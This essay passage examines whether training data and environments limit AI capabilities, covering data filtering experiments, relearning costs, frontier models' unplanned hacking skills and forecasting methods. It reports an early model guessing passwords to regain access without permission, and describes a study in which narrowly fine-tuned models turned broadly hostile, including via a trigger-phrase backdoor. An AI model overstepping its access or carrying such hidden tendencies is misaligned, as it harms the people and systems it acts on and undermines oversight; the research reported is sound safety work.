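Deleting every document about a subject still leaves fragments of it in documents about other things. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, picked up some basic French from occasional French sentences quoted on English web pages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, give this example to explain why they filtered individual tokens. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they removed medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve neighbouring subjects such as biology.

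Rathi and Radford trained a small classifier to decide whether each token was medical. It used the words on both sides of the token, because a word like "virus" can refer to an infection or a computer program. They then tried two forms of token filtering. In the milder one, the model still read the medical tokens but wasn't trained to predict them. The stricter one also replaced those tokens with a placeholder. For comparison, they trained other models after deleting whole documents that a classifier had labelled medical.

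Token filtering reduced biology ability less than document filtering did for the same loss of medical ability. The largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored close to chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the American medical licensing exam. Token filtering slightly lowered their biology scores and had no noticeable effect on more distant subjects. When asked open questions about health, the models could use medical words but seldom correctly, and one wrote that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

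### What a compute slowdown measures

Exam scores near chance cannot show whether one filter works better than another, so Rathi and Radford also measured a *compute slowdown*. Suppose a filtered model, trained with an amount of computation *C*, reaches a certain prediction loss on medical text. An unfiltered model could reach the same loss with a smaller amount, *C*′. Then

slowdown = *C* / *C*′

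A slowdown of 10 means that a model trained on filtered data is only as good at medicine as a model trained on unfiltered data with a tenth of the computation. For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with the stricter form of token filtering.

We can convert these slowdowns into model sizes because Rathi and Radford gave each model roughly the amount of training that makes the best use of its computation, and under that rule computation grows with the square of the number of parameters. A slowdown of 30 therefore makes the large model about as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters, and a slowdown of 7,000 makes it about as good as one with 21 million. The smallest model in the study had 61 million parameters, so the 7,000 figure seems to depend on extending the trend beyond the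 measured range and is best read as a rough estimate.

Both forms of filtering worked better as the models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, with the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widening. This favours the view that the environment sets a limit. Larger models generalise better, so the gap should have narrowed if general skill could replace the missing text.

However, a growing slowdown does not mean that the filtered models had stopped improving. Suppose that loss on medical text falls in proportion to *C*^(−α) without filtering and *C*^(−β) with it, where β is smaller than α, and that both curves start at the same point. The slowdown then grows in proportion to

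*C*^(1 − β/α)

If β is half of α, 100 times as much computation makes the slowdown ten times as large, even though the filtered model also gets better at medicine. The result is evidence that missing data become a greater handicap with scale, but it is not evidence that a filtered model's ability stops at some fixed level.

### Making knowledge harder to relearn

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further than filtering by training a model to be bad at the unwanted subject. They removed the documents with the most medical content, which made up 20% of the tokens, and adjusted the model at regular intervals during pretraining to predict some of those documents worse. Afterwards, they trained each model on medical papers and counted the tokens it needed to match the unfiltered model's loss on other medical papers. The table gives these counts in millions.

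| Model size (parameters) | Document filtering | Token filtering | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, medical knowledge took more than 20 times as many tokens to relearn after DETER as after document filtering alone. DETER also weakened biology knowledge somewhat, though less than medical knowledge. Yet every model recovered, and even 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining data.

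The figures for document filtering are surprisingly low, since 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, is too little text to learn medicine from. The models may have lowered their loss partly by adapting to the style of medical papers, which the unfiltered model had no special training in. DETER is also an imperfect test of the claim about environments, because it adds feedback that penalises medical knowledge, whereas filtering only removes the reward for it.

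Another approach lets a model learn the subject but keeps the knowledge in a part that developers can remove. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and reserved some of its internal units for biology. Articles labelled as biology changed only those units, which the researchers set to zero after training. The model then needed 92 million tokens to relearn biology. A model trained without biology articles needed 85 million, and one trained without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry and environmental science needed 92 million. A model whose biology knowledge was suppressed after training by a standard method needed 13 million.

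Localising the knowledge therefore lasted about as long as filtering. Its main advantage was that the model lost less general ability for the same loss of biology knowledge, though training took about 6% more computation. It also worked better when some of the data was mislabelled. When Shilov and colleagues tried to remove Spanish from a model trained on English and Spanish stories, unlabelled Spanish text still mostly changed the units reserved for Spanish.

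Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once, in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Each subject has its own module, which developers can switch on for trusted users and off for everyone else. One such model could approximate several models, each trained with a different subject filtered out. Switching off a module would make little difference if the model could easily recover the missing subject using its general skill. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, has not used the method in its production models.

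### Biological models trained without viruses

Some biological models learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of human writing. Evo 2, for example, learned to predict the next letter of DNA by training on about 9 trillion letters. Its developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi, out of the training data. According to *The time window before biological AI spreads*, this made Evo 2 worse at modelling the sequences of human viruses and at making predictions based on them.

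Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested how well a version of Evo 2 could predict the effects of mutations in human viruses. The rank correlation between its predictions and laboratory measurements was only 0.034, where 1 is perfect agreement. Further training on viral sequences raised it to 0.164, close to the score of a protein model trained on unfiltered data.

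Wei and colleagues also found that the restored ability carried over to viruses similar to those in the further training, but faded as the viruses became less closely related. Evo 2 soon became good at modelling a virus species missing from that training if close relatives were included. When they withheld a whole genus, a broader group than a species, Evo 2 improved only partly in one case and hardly at all in another.

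The filtered Evo 2 model also appeared to hold some relevant information already. A simple statistical tool that used the model's internal activity predicted the effects of mutations about as well as it did with an unfiltered model. But the tool first had to be trained on laboratory measurements, so some of its predictive ability may have come from that data.

Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, likewise found that further training on the excluded viruses improved some of Evo 2's abilities. Maiwald and colleagues point out that nobody has an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so it is unclear how much the original filtering achieved. To compare filtered and unfiltered models, they trained protein models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins.

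The filtered models were worse than the unfiltered ones at modelling viral proteins and about as good at modelling other proteins. Again, the difference grew with model size. From the smallest model to the largest, the filtered series improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered series at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for mutations in other proteins. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some families of viruses, performance fell mostly on those families. However, a single family accounted for much of the overall loss, so the average makes the effect look broader than it was.

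Further training on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance, for less than $80 of computing even for the largest model. The cost rose with model size and might become an obstacle for much larger models. Training on measurements from only non-viral proteins brought the largest filtered model 63% of the way to the unfiltered model's original score on viral mutations. The unfiltered model also improved with this training and stayed ahead. General knowledge of proteins can therefore replace some, but not all, knowledge of viruses.

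Each of these tests measures performance on viral sequences, not the ability to cause harm. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that filtering such models slows or deters misuse but does not block it, because anyone can retrain a public model on public data.

### Other ways to get what is missing

A model may also learn the removed knowledge from text the filter missed. When Rathi and Radford deliberately mislabelled some tokens, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Deleting more text partly compensated for this, but it somewhat weakened the model's other abilities. They warn that filtering might stop becoming more effective as models are scaled up, because a sufficiently capable model could learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that get through.

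Even with a perfect filter, a model could still combine harmless material into something harmful. *No Safe Dose* (2026) describes image generators trained without any pictures that a classifier had labelled unsafe. One of them still produced unsafe images 16.6% of the time, and further training on only safe pictures raised this to 25.3%. *No Safe Dose* argues that pictures missed by the filter do not explain the result. A likely reason is that a model that can draw people, weapons and blood has all the parts of a violent scene. This would count against the strong version of the claim but fits the moderate one.

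Facts are harder to put together in this way. By the data processing inequality, a model cannot work out by thinking alone an experimental result that the remaining documents neither report nor imply. But it may still infer a fact that they do imply, like the identity of the unnamed city in *Connecting the Dots*.

A model with tools may be able to look up information that was removed from its training data. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search tool can find the information, a person could use the tool without the model. This is a good reply if the attacker needs only the information, but a weaker one if the attacker also needs help understanding and applying it. Combining filtering with a method that disrupts how a model processes dangerous text made their models less able to use such information when it was in the prompt. Every defence they tested failed when an attacker could both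 retrain the model and supply the information.

In a discussion of modular training titled *Does GRAM remain useful when models become capable of learning continually*, a reader asked whether future models could recover the missing knowledge themselves. The reply was that this would still take more effort, since a model might have to read millions of tokens of virology first. If so, filtering would make an ability harder to acquire without ruling it out, as the weak version of the claim would predict. None of these experiments properly tests whether models could recover the knowledge, because the language models had at most 6.9 billion parameters and none could spend days searching for information, running experiments and reasoning about the results.

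### Facts and general skills

Filtering works well when only a small, recognisable part of the data teaches something and the model needs that part for little else. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is why they succeeded in filtering out scientific knowledge while earlier attempts to filter out toxic language had mixed results. A specific fact about a virus appears in relatively few documents, whereas a model can develop a tendency to be rude from almost any collection of human writing, because rudeness needs no precise information. Bengio and colleagues similarly report that filtering seems more effective against broad domains of knowledge than against narrower behaviours.

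General reasoning is a capability rather than a propensity, but it is hard to remove for a related reason. Training on legal arguments, mathematical proofs, repair manuals or detective stories teaches a model to keep track of facts and work out what follows from them. A developer who deleted every text that teaches this would have little left to train on, and the model would be useless.

Many skills fall between these extremes. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists hacking as a case in which filtering may not work, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. A developer can delete descriptions of known attacks and leave hacking tasks out of later training. But training a model to repair software still rewards at least the first two of the four steps in writing an exploit, which are reading the code and making it fail. Filtering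 could keep a model from learning to write exploits only if one of the remaining steps depended on knowledge that ordinary programming doesn't teach.

The same paper treats it as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge in practice from harmless data that passed a filter. It also notes that one form of filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, a family of OpenAI models with public weights. Developers often do not publish how much data they removed or how much computation they used to remove it, so outsiders can seldom tell whether a filter failed because it let too much dangerous text through or because the model could acquire the ability without the removed text.

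## Dangerous abilities that were not training targets

The models in the filtering experiments were too small to do serious harm. Developers of the largest models sometimes disclose which abilities they did not train for, and anyone with access can then test whether the model has them anyway. This evidence is best for hacking, because a computer can check whether an exploit works and because Anthropic published scores on the same few tests for successive models during 2026.

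### A sudden jump in April

Anthropic attributed Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skill to better coding, reasoning and autonomy, not to explicit training. Only a month earlier, Anthropic's then-current model Opus 4.6 was good at finding flaws in software but almost never exploited them successfully. When Carlini and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 flaws it had found in the Firefox browser, it produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. In the same experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and gained partial control in another 29 attempts.

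They also had both models look for flaws in about a thousand open-source projects, and graded the worst crash each could cause on a five-level scale. From roughly 7,000 starting points, Opus 4.6 got past the second level once. Mythos Preview reached the fifth level, complete control over what the program does next, on ten targets. On ExploitGym, a public benchmark of 898 known vulnerabilities, Opus 4.6 exploited 15 within two hours each and Mythos Preview exploited 157, according to *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026).

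Carlini and colleagues argue that the improvements that made the model better at repairing flaws also made it better at exploiting them. The hypothetical company in the introduction was looking for this transfer when it trained a model on debugging and tested it on attacks. However, Carlini and colleagues inferred the cause from what they knew about the training, and did not train a second model with weaker coding skills for comparison.

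The model is unlikely to have produced its best results from memory, because many of the flaws it found were new to everyone and no training document could have described them. The training text may still have included methods for exploiting flaws of that type, but in at least one case the model seems to have gone beyond what the text contained. Seunghyun Lee, who helped create a benchmark called ExploitBench, had once discussed a possible attack on a known flaw with another expert, and they dismissed it as too complex. Cheng and colleagues quote him as saying that Mythos Preview carried it out flawlessly, although nobody had published anything about it.

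### Trying to hold the skill back

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 about a week after announcing Mythos Preview. While training Opus 4.7, Anthropic "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities", meaning it tried to weaken the model's hacking skills more than its other skills.

Opus 4.7 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on two tests. On CyberGym, where a model must reproduce known flaws from a description, Opus 4.7 scored 73.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 73.8%, a difference that chance alone could easily produce with 1,507 tasks. On the Firefox test, Anthropic reports that Opus 4.7 produced working exploits in three of 250 attempts (1.2%). On a set of 12 flawed smart contracts (programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency), Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview were the only models to exploit one particular contract.

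The flat scores could mean that the effort failed. But Opus 4.7 was also notably better than Opus 4.6 at advanced software engineering. If hacking skill normally rises with coding skill, the effort may have cancelled out an increase. To find out, Anthropic would have to compare Opus 4.7 with a version trained without the effort.

Opus 4.8, the next model in the series, did better, scoring 78.8% on CyberGym and producing working Firefox exploits in 8.8% of attempts. It gained at least partial control in 68.8% of attempts, up from 35.2% for the previous model.

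### Opus 5

The most informative case is Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and safeguards, states that the company did not deliberately train the model on cybersecurity tasks. Willison quotes a stronger statement from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*: "we’ve intentionally avoided training Opus 5 on cyber tasks". The same passage states that Anthropic also avoided such training for Opus 4.8.

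The system card compares these two models with Sonnet 5, a less capable model, and with Mythos 5, which succeeded Mythos Preview in June. Anthropic turned off the safeguards that normally block such requests, so the scores measure the models' abilities rather than what the public can get them to do.

| Test | Sonnet 5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: average stages reached, out of 16 | 4.18 | 5.56 | 10.14 | 10.80 |
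| ExploitBench: share of stages reached in three trials | 31% | 40% | 70% | 78% |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits | 0 | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with any finding | – | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz: complete exploits | – | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox: at least partial control | – | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox: working exploits | – | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| CyScenarioBench: challenges solved | 3.3% | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

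ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. A model receives a vulnerable version and the patch that fixes it, and must write an exploit. Software checks how many of 16 stages the model reached, from triggering the flaw to running arbitrary code. Each model made 410 attempts, five at each flaw under each of two conditions. In one condition, the test software prompted models that gave up early to keep trying, and the averages in the table come from that condition. The 99 complete exploits are successful attempts on only 41 flaws, so many of them must have used the same flaws.

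On OSS-Fuzz, the model gets less help, starting from one of about 830 points in 228 open-source projects with no clue about where a flaw might be. (The 61.5% reported for Opus 4.8 on this test in the earlier system card for Mythos 5 is the share of targets on which it found nothing.) CyScenarioBench tests whether a model can plan and carry out an operation with many dependent stages on a simulated network. The security company Irregular developed the test, wrote the scenarios from scratch and keeps them private. On ExploitGym, Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 when both had two hours per task.

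### From 2 exploits to 99

The improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is strong evidence against using a list of training tasks to predict a model's abilities. Anthropic says neither model trained on cyber tasks, yet the success rate on ExploitBench rose from 0.5% to 24%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 likewise attributes that model's security skills to general ability rather than targeted training. Across these three models, none of which practiced deliberately, the number of complete exploits therefore rose with general ability, from 0 for Sonnet 5 to 2 for Opus 4.8 and 99 for Opus 5.

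A defender of the strong version, which holds that learners acquire only abilities at rewarded tasks, can reply that pretraining had rewarded all three models for predicting accounts of attacks. The objection is fair, because Anthropic reports cleaning and filtering its data but doesn't report removing writing about computer security.

However, the objection doesn't explain the improvement. Opus 4.8 was presumably trained on much of the same material, yet it completed only two exploits. Unless Anthropic trained Opus 5 on far more text about exploits, the improvement must have another cause, most likely the model's greater skill at programming and at working for a long time without help.

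The result is compatible with the moderate version, which requires only that the component skills earned reward somewhere. Pretraining text covers all the steps of writing an exploit. Training on ordinary programming rewards the earlier steps but seldom rewards the last one, turning a failure into control of the machine. If the moderate version is right, a model without targeted practice should be weakest at that last step. This matches the results for Opus 5, which found flaws on OSS-Fuzz about as often as Mythos 5 but completed far fewer exploits.

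### Did Mythos 5 practise hacking?

SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* reports that Anthropic says it deliberately created the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 by not training Opus 5 on offensive tasks. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* also attributes part of the gap to avoiding relevant training. This could explain the gap only if Mythos 5 did receive such training, in which case the gap may indicate how much targeted practice adds.

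Anthropic has not said that it trained Mythos 5 for cyber tasks. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (the same model with and without certain safeguards) describes the training data in the same general terms as the card for Opus 5, and introduces Mythos 5's cyber scores without saying whether the model was trained for such tasks. The cards for Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 describe those models as not optimised for cyber capabilities. The lack of a similar statement about Mythos 5 is suggestive, but it's not evidence of targeted training.

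Mythos Preview allows a better comparison, because Anthropic did describe its training. The table below adds earlier models to the Firefox results. The last column gives the share of attempts that reached at least partial control and went on to become a working exploit.

| Model | At least partial control | Working exploit | Share completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 8.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 35.2% | 1.2% | 3% |
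| Opus 4.8 | 68.8% | 8.8% | 13% |
| Opus 5 | 87.2% | 52.4% | 60% |
| Mythos Preview | 86.8% | 70.8% | 82% |
| Mythos 5 | 90.0% | 88.4% | 98% |

Opus 5 and Mythos Preview gained partial control equally often, but Mythos Preview was much better at completing the exploit. It also completed 12 exploits on OSS-Fuzz, against four for Opus 5. If Anthropic's April statement is accurate, Mythos Preview had no explicit training in hacking, yet it beat Opus 5 at the same step where Opus 5 falls behind Mythos 5. Targeted practice would then not be needed to explain most of the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5. Epoch AI also describes Mythos 5's improvement over Mythos Preview on cyber benchmarks as modest, so there is little sign that Anthropic added much new practice.

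General ability, at least as Anthropic measures it, also doesn't explain why Opus 5 and Mythos 5 differed so much at finishing an exploit. On the company's index, which combines many benchmarks, Opus 5 scored 162.1 and Mythos 5 scored 161.3, a difference well within the margin of error.

One possible reason is a difference in training data that Anthropic's wording allows. Not *explicitly* training a model to hack is a weaker commitment than *intentionally avoiding* cyber tasks. A large collection of programming exercises will probably include some about security, such as repairing a vulnerability and proving that the repair works. Anthropic could have kept these for Mythos Preview and removed them for Opus 5, and both statements would be true. The gap would then show how much incidental practice helps. Anthropic might also have weakened the skill in Opus 5 directly, as it tried to do in Opus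 4.7, though the system card mentions only the absence of deliberate training. Finally, the Mythos models may differ in some other way, such as size.

### The British tests

The gap largely disappears in tests that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran on early versions of Opus 5. The Institute used *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks that a model has to attack in many steps, and allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt. It concluded that Opus 5 performed similarly to Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, according to findings that Anthropic reprints in the system card.

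On a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", Opus 5 succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 had succeeded in 6 of 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance. At the time, no model had completed "Doing Life", a similar network with basic defences. Opus 5 got as far as step 22 of 23, one further than any earlier model, but completed fewer steps on average than either Mythos model. On "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system, Opus 5 got further on average than Mythos 5 but not as far as Mythos Preview, the only model to have completed it.

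These networks contain weaknesses that are common in real ones, including outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. An attacker mainly has to recognise the weaknesses and link them in a long plan, whereas writing a new browser exploit requires more specialised skill. Opus 5 may therefore match Mythos 5 on the ranges because its general improvements in long, independent work are enough there. This can't be the whole explanation, since CyScenarioBench also tests long plans and Mythos 5 was clearly ahead on it, though that result comes from only nine challenges.

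The Institute also warns that its ranges are small, that nobody defends them while the model attacks, and that the model starts with access to the network. Under those conditions, it judged Opus 5 capable of attacking small company networks with weak security.

The British results are more worrying for a forecaster than the exploit scores, because a developer that avoids cyber tasks in training may still produce a model that matches its most capable model at network attacks, even if the new model is worse at writing exploits.

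### Other explanations for the scores

Anthropic doesn't publish enough about its models to rule out differences in size. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in a DeepLearning.AI newsletter, lists Mythos 5's parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods among the undisclosed details. Fable 5 costs twice as much per token as Opus 5, which is consistent with Fable 5 being a larger model, though companies also set prices for other reasons.

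Model size matters for the comparison with Mythos 5, because a larger model might finish more exploits without extra practice. It matters less for the improvement over Opus 4.8. Even if Opus 5 became better at hacking because it is larger than Opus 4.8, it still acquired an ability that its developer had not chosen to train.

Security writing in the training text could have helped Opus 5 more than earlier models. Its training data run until May 2026, so they may include descriptions of some of the flaws in ExploitBench and the Firefox test, all of which had patches by then. CyScenarioBench avoids this problem because its scenarios are private. On that test, Opus 5 solved 33.7% of challenges and Opus 4.8 solved 24.4%, a much smaller improvement than on ExploitBench. But the two tests measure different skills, so this difference doesn't show how much descriptions of particular flaws helped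 Opus 5.

Synthetic data raise a harder problem. Anthropic trained Opus 5 partly on text generated by other models, and the system card doesn't name those models. If Mythos Preview wrote some of the text, Opus 5 could have learned from a model that was already an expert at exploits. Yue and colleagues found that training on a stronger model's solutions can add abilities that reinforcement learning did not add. The solutions would not have to mention attacks, because an expert's methodical search for the cause of a crash demonstrates much of what an attacker does. A developer could describe all these examples as ordinary programming.

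All these conclusions depend on Anthropic's own account of what it trained Opus 5 to do. The company had a reason to stress that it had not taught the model to hack. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic had taken Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline the month before because the Trump administration was concerned about foreign nationals using them. The restrictions were later lifted. Willison hoped that the lack of exploit training would keep the government from shutting down Opus 5 too.

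Outsiders can check the scores more easily than the explanation for them. The UK Institute ran its own tests, and the creators of ExploitBench verified Anthropic's results and transcripts for Mythos Preview. But nobody outside Anthropic can search the training record for cyber tasks, and Anthropic writes only that Opus 5's security skills *likely* come from general improvements. It could provide much better evidence by training two copies of a smaller model on the same programming tasks, adding exploit practice for just one, and publishing both sets of scores.

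### Models trained for security, and models that may have been

When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it called this the first model it had directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities. The model's skill at finding vulnerabilities is therefore not evidence of transfer from other training, though any skill at exploiting them might be.

OpenAI's statement also makes later models harder to interpret. According to The Decoder, the UK Institute found that GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview, and cited the result as part of a trend in which attack skills emerge as a by-product of general progress. GPT-5.5 is a doubtful example of this trend, because OpenAI had already begun training models directly on part of the task. If OpenAI continued to do so, the trend reflects direct training as well as general progress.

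Training a model directly to find flaws may also do little to improve its ability to exploit them. In Anthropic's comparison on ExploitBench, GPT-5.5 reached an average of 4.44 stages, fewer than Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had avoided giving cyber training. GPT-5.5 might have done better with the tools OpenAI supplies with its models, but the comparison used software written by the benchmark's creators.

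Anthropic's newer Mythos models still rank above Opus 5 on cyber tests, as Mythos 5 did in the summer. The system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the two models match or exceed Mythos 5 on Anthropic's cyber tests, and that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all of them, including ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, the Firefox test and ExploitGym. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November, and its *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the Mythos series as the company's most capable for cybersecurity and biology research. A company that offers a model for security work has a clear reason to train it on security tasks. Unless Anthropic states that it did not, results from these models can show how fast the ability is growing but can't establish where it comes from. Opus 5 is weaker at hacking but remains better evidence about transfer, because Anthropic said what it had left out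 of the model's training.

### When narrow training changes behaviour broadly

Being able to attack a computer is different from tending to do so. While Anthropic was using an early version of Opus 5 internally, a service accidentally logged the model out, and it tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. Almost any language model could suggest common passwords, but Anthropic's monitors were concerned that this one tried them without permission.

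Tendencies can also spread far beyond the training tasks. In the best-known example, *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 short exchanges in which a user asked for ordinary code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning it. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do if it ruled the world.

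On a selected set of these questions, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time. Its answers included the claim that AI should enslave humans and dangerous advice to a bored user. The original GPT-4o never gave such answers to these questions. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*, because nobody had trained the model to be hostile in general.

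A comparison model learned from the same insecure code, but in its examples the user asked for the flaws, explaining that they were for a computer security class. That model did not become hostile, so the code alone can't explain the change in the first model. The first model's 6,000 examples all showed an assistant harming users who trusted it, and a general tendency to be harmful would fit all of them. This tendency may be easier to learn than being harmful only when writing code, much as one method of addition can be easier to learn than many separate sums.

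This is transfer of a propensity, not a capability, because the harmful answers required no knowledge or skill that the original model lacked. GPT-4o could already write a speech for a villain who wanted to enslave humanity when a user asked for one. The fine-tuning made it more likely to produce such text without being asked.

In another experiment in the study, the researchers trained a model to write insecure code only when the request contained a trigger phrase. Afterwards, the model was broadly hostile when the phrase was present and usually behaved normally when it was absent. The model had the same knowledge in both cases, so the trigger must have changed its tendencies, not its abilities.

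Reluctance, however, does not explain why Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 5, so making it more willing would not have given it Opus 5's success rate. Anthropic had turned off the safeguards, and in half the ExploitBench attempts the test software told models that stopped early to keep trying, but Opus 4.8 still completed only two exploits.

Emergent misalignment is therefore not evidence against the claim that training environments limit capabilities, though people sometimes cite it as a case of narrow training with broad effects. It does show that a developer can't infer a model's propensities from the subject matter of its training tasks. The same misalignment would be more dangerous in a stronger model. GPT-4o could generate text about wanting to harm people but had few ways of harming them, whereas a model with Opus 5's skills would already be able to attack a weakly defended network.

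## What this means for forecasting dangerous capabilities

A forecaster who judged Opus 5 by its list of training tasks would have expected it to be poor at hacking, since Anthropic says it left cyber tasks out. Forecasters can also extrapolate from a model's general ability, or measure the component skills of a dangerous task before any model can do the whole task. The EU code requires its signatories to estimate when their next model will reach a new level of risk. Because each method fails in different circumstances, developers making such estimates will usually need more than one.

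### Listing what training rewards

A list of training tasks is stronger evidence that a model will gain the abilities on it than that it won't gain others. If a developer plans to reward a model for writing exploits, which software can check in seconds, the model will very probably get better at writing them. Forecasters can infer that a model won't gain an unlisted ability only if that ability depends on something the rest of training doesn't supply, as virology did in the filtering experiments. Hacking overlaps so much with programming that its absence from the list is weak evidence that a model won't learn it.

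The list is also hard to write. OpenAI's researchers could not foresee everything that a game of hide-and-seek would reward, and a frontier model trains on far more than one game. Developers buy some of their RL tasks from specialised companies, and Epoch AI reports that these suppliers don't always know how customers use the tasks. For instance, a supplier may not know whether a customer is running RL on a task or only using it to produce good solutions for a model to copy.

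### Extrapolating general ability

Extrapolation works for a dangerous ability only if that ability rises with general ability. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Richard Ren and colleagues, tested this by combining scores on ordinary benchmarks into the single weighted average that best told models apart. Scores on WMDP, the multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to weapons, correlated closely with this average. Epoch AI later found a similar common factor in newer benchmarks, and a smaller one that separated models good at long tasks using tools from models good at mathematics and images.

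Developers already use general capability to judge dangerous capabilities. Anthropic writes that it is hard to be fully confident about whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make a chemical or biological weapon. It assumes that Opus 5 could, because Opus 5 is broadly more capable than older models for which it had already made that assumption. General scores are less useful for comparing similar models. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 have nearly the same overall score but differ widely at completing exploits. They also did about equally well on Anthropic's automated chemical and biological tests, yet Anthropic concluded from other evidence that Mythos 5 is stronger in this field.

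The best-known measure of progress over time is the *time horizon*, developed by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and computer security, and has models attempt the same tasks. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it then fits a logistic curve to each model's results. We can write the curve as

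P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *t* is the time a person needs and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model succeeds half the time, so *h* is its 50% time horizon. The horizon at which it succeeds 80% of the time is shorter. If β were 1, it would be a quarter of *h*. Both figures describe how difficult a task the model can do, not how long it can work.

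Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. The best public models reach 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, up from about one hour in March 2025.

The rate of growth is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis tried, whereas one plausible kind of error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The same proportional increase in horizon is also harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for models than two-minute tasks.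 A tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Ajeya Cotra's forecasts show how hard it is to use such noisy measurements. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, extrapolated the trend and predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. Soon after, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In March she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecasts for software already felt much too conservative. The November figure of 27 hours is close to her original forecast, though METR used new tasks to measure it.

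Extrapolation was less accurate for hacking. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. A seven-month error would hardly matter in a forecast for the next decade, but defenders who had planned around the trend would have had about seven months less to prepare than they expected. That is about twice the time between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview and its release of Opus 5.

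The trend may also not apply to every danger. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. METR's November tests included tasks that require judgement, such as designing a new evaluation for AI systems. METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Ordinary work inside AI companies seems harder for models than benchmark tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that at 80% reliability, horizons estimated from METR's data are 33 times as long as those OpenAI reports for its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's.

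Writing exploits resembles the tasks METR uses, so a software trend is a reasonable guide to progress in it. A forecaster who applied the same doubling time to practical laboratory work with biological agents, which doesn't resemble those tasks, would probably predict that ability too early.

### Why whole tasks can appear suddenly

The third method, measuring component skills, can give warning of abilities that seem to appear suddenly. If a task has ten steps that must all succeed, and each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, the whole task succeeds with probability *p*¹⁰.

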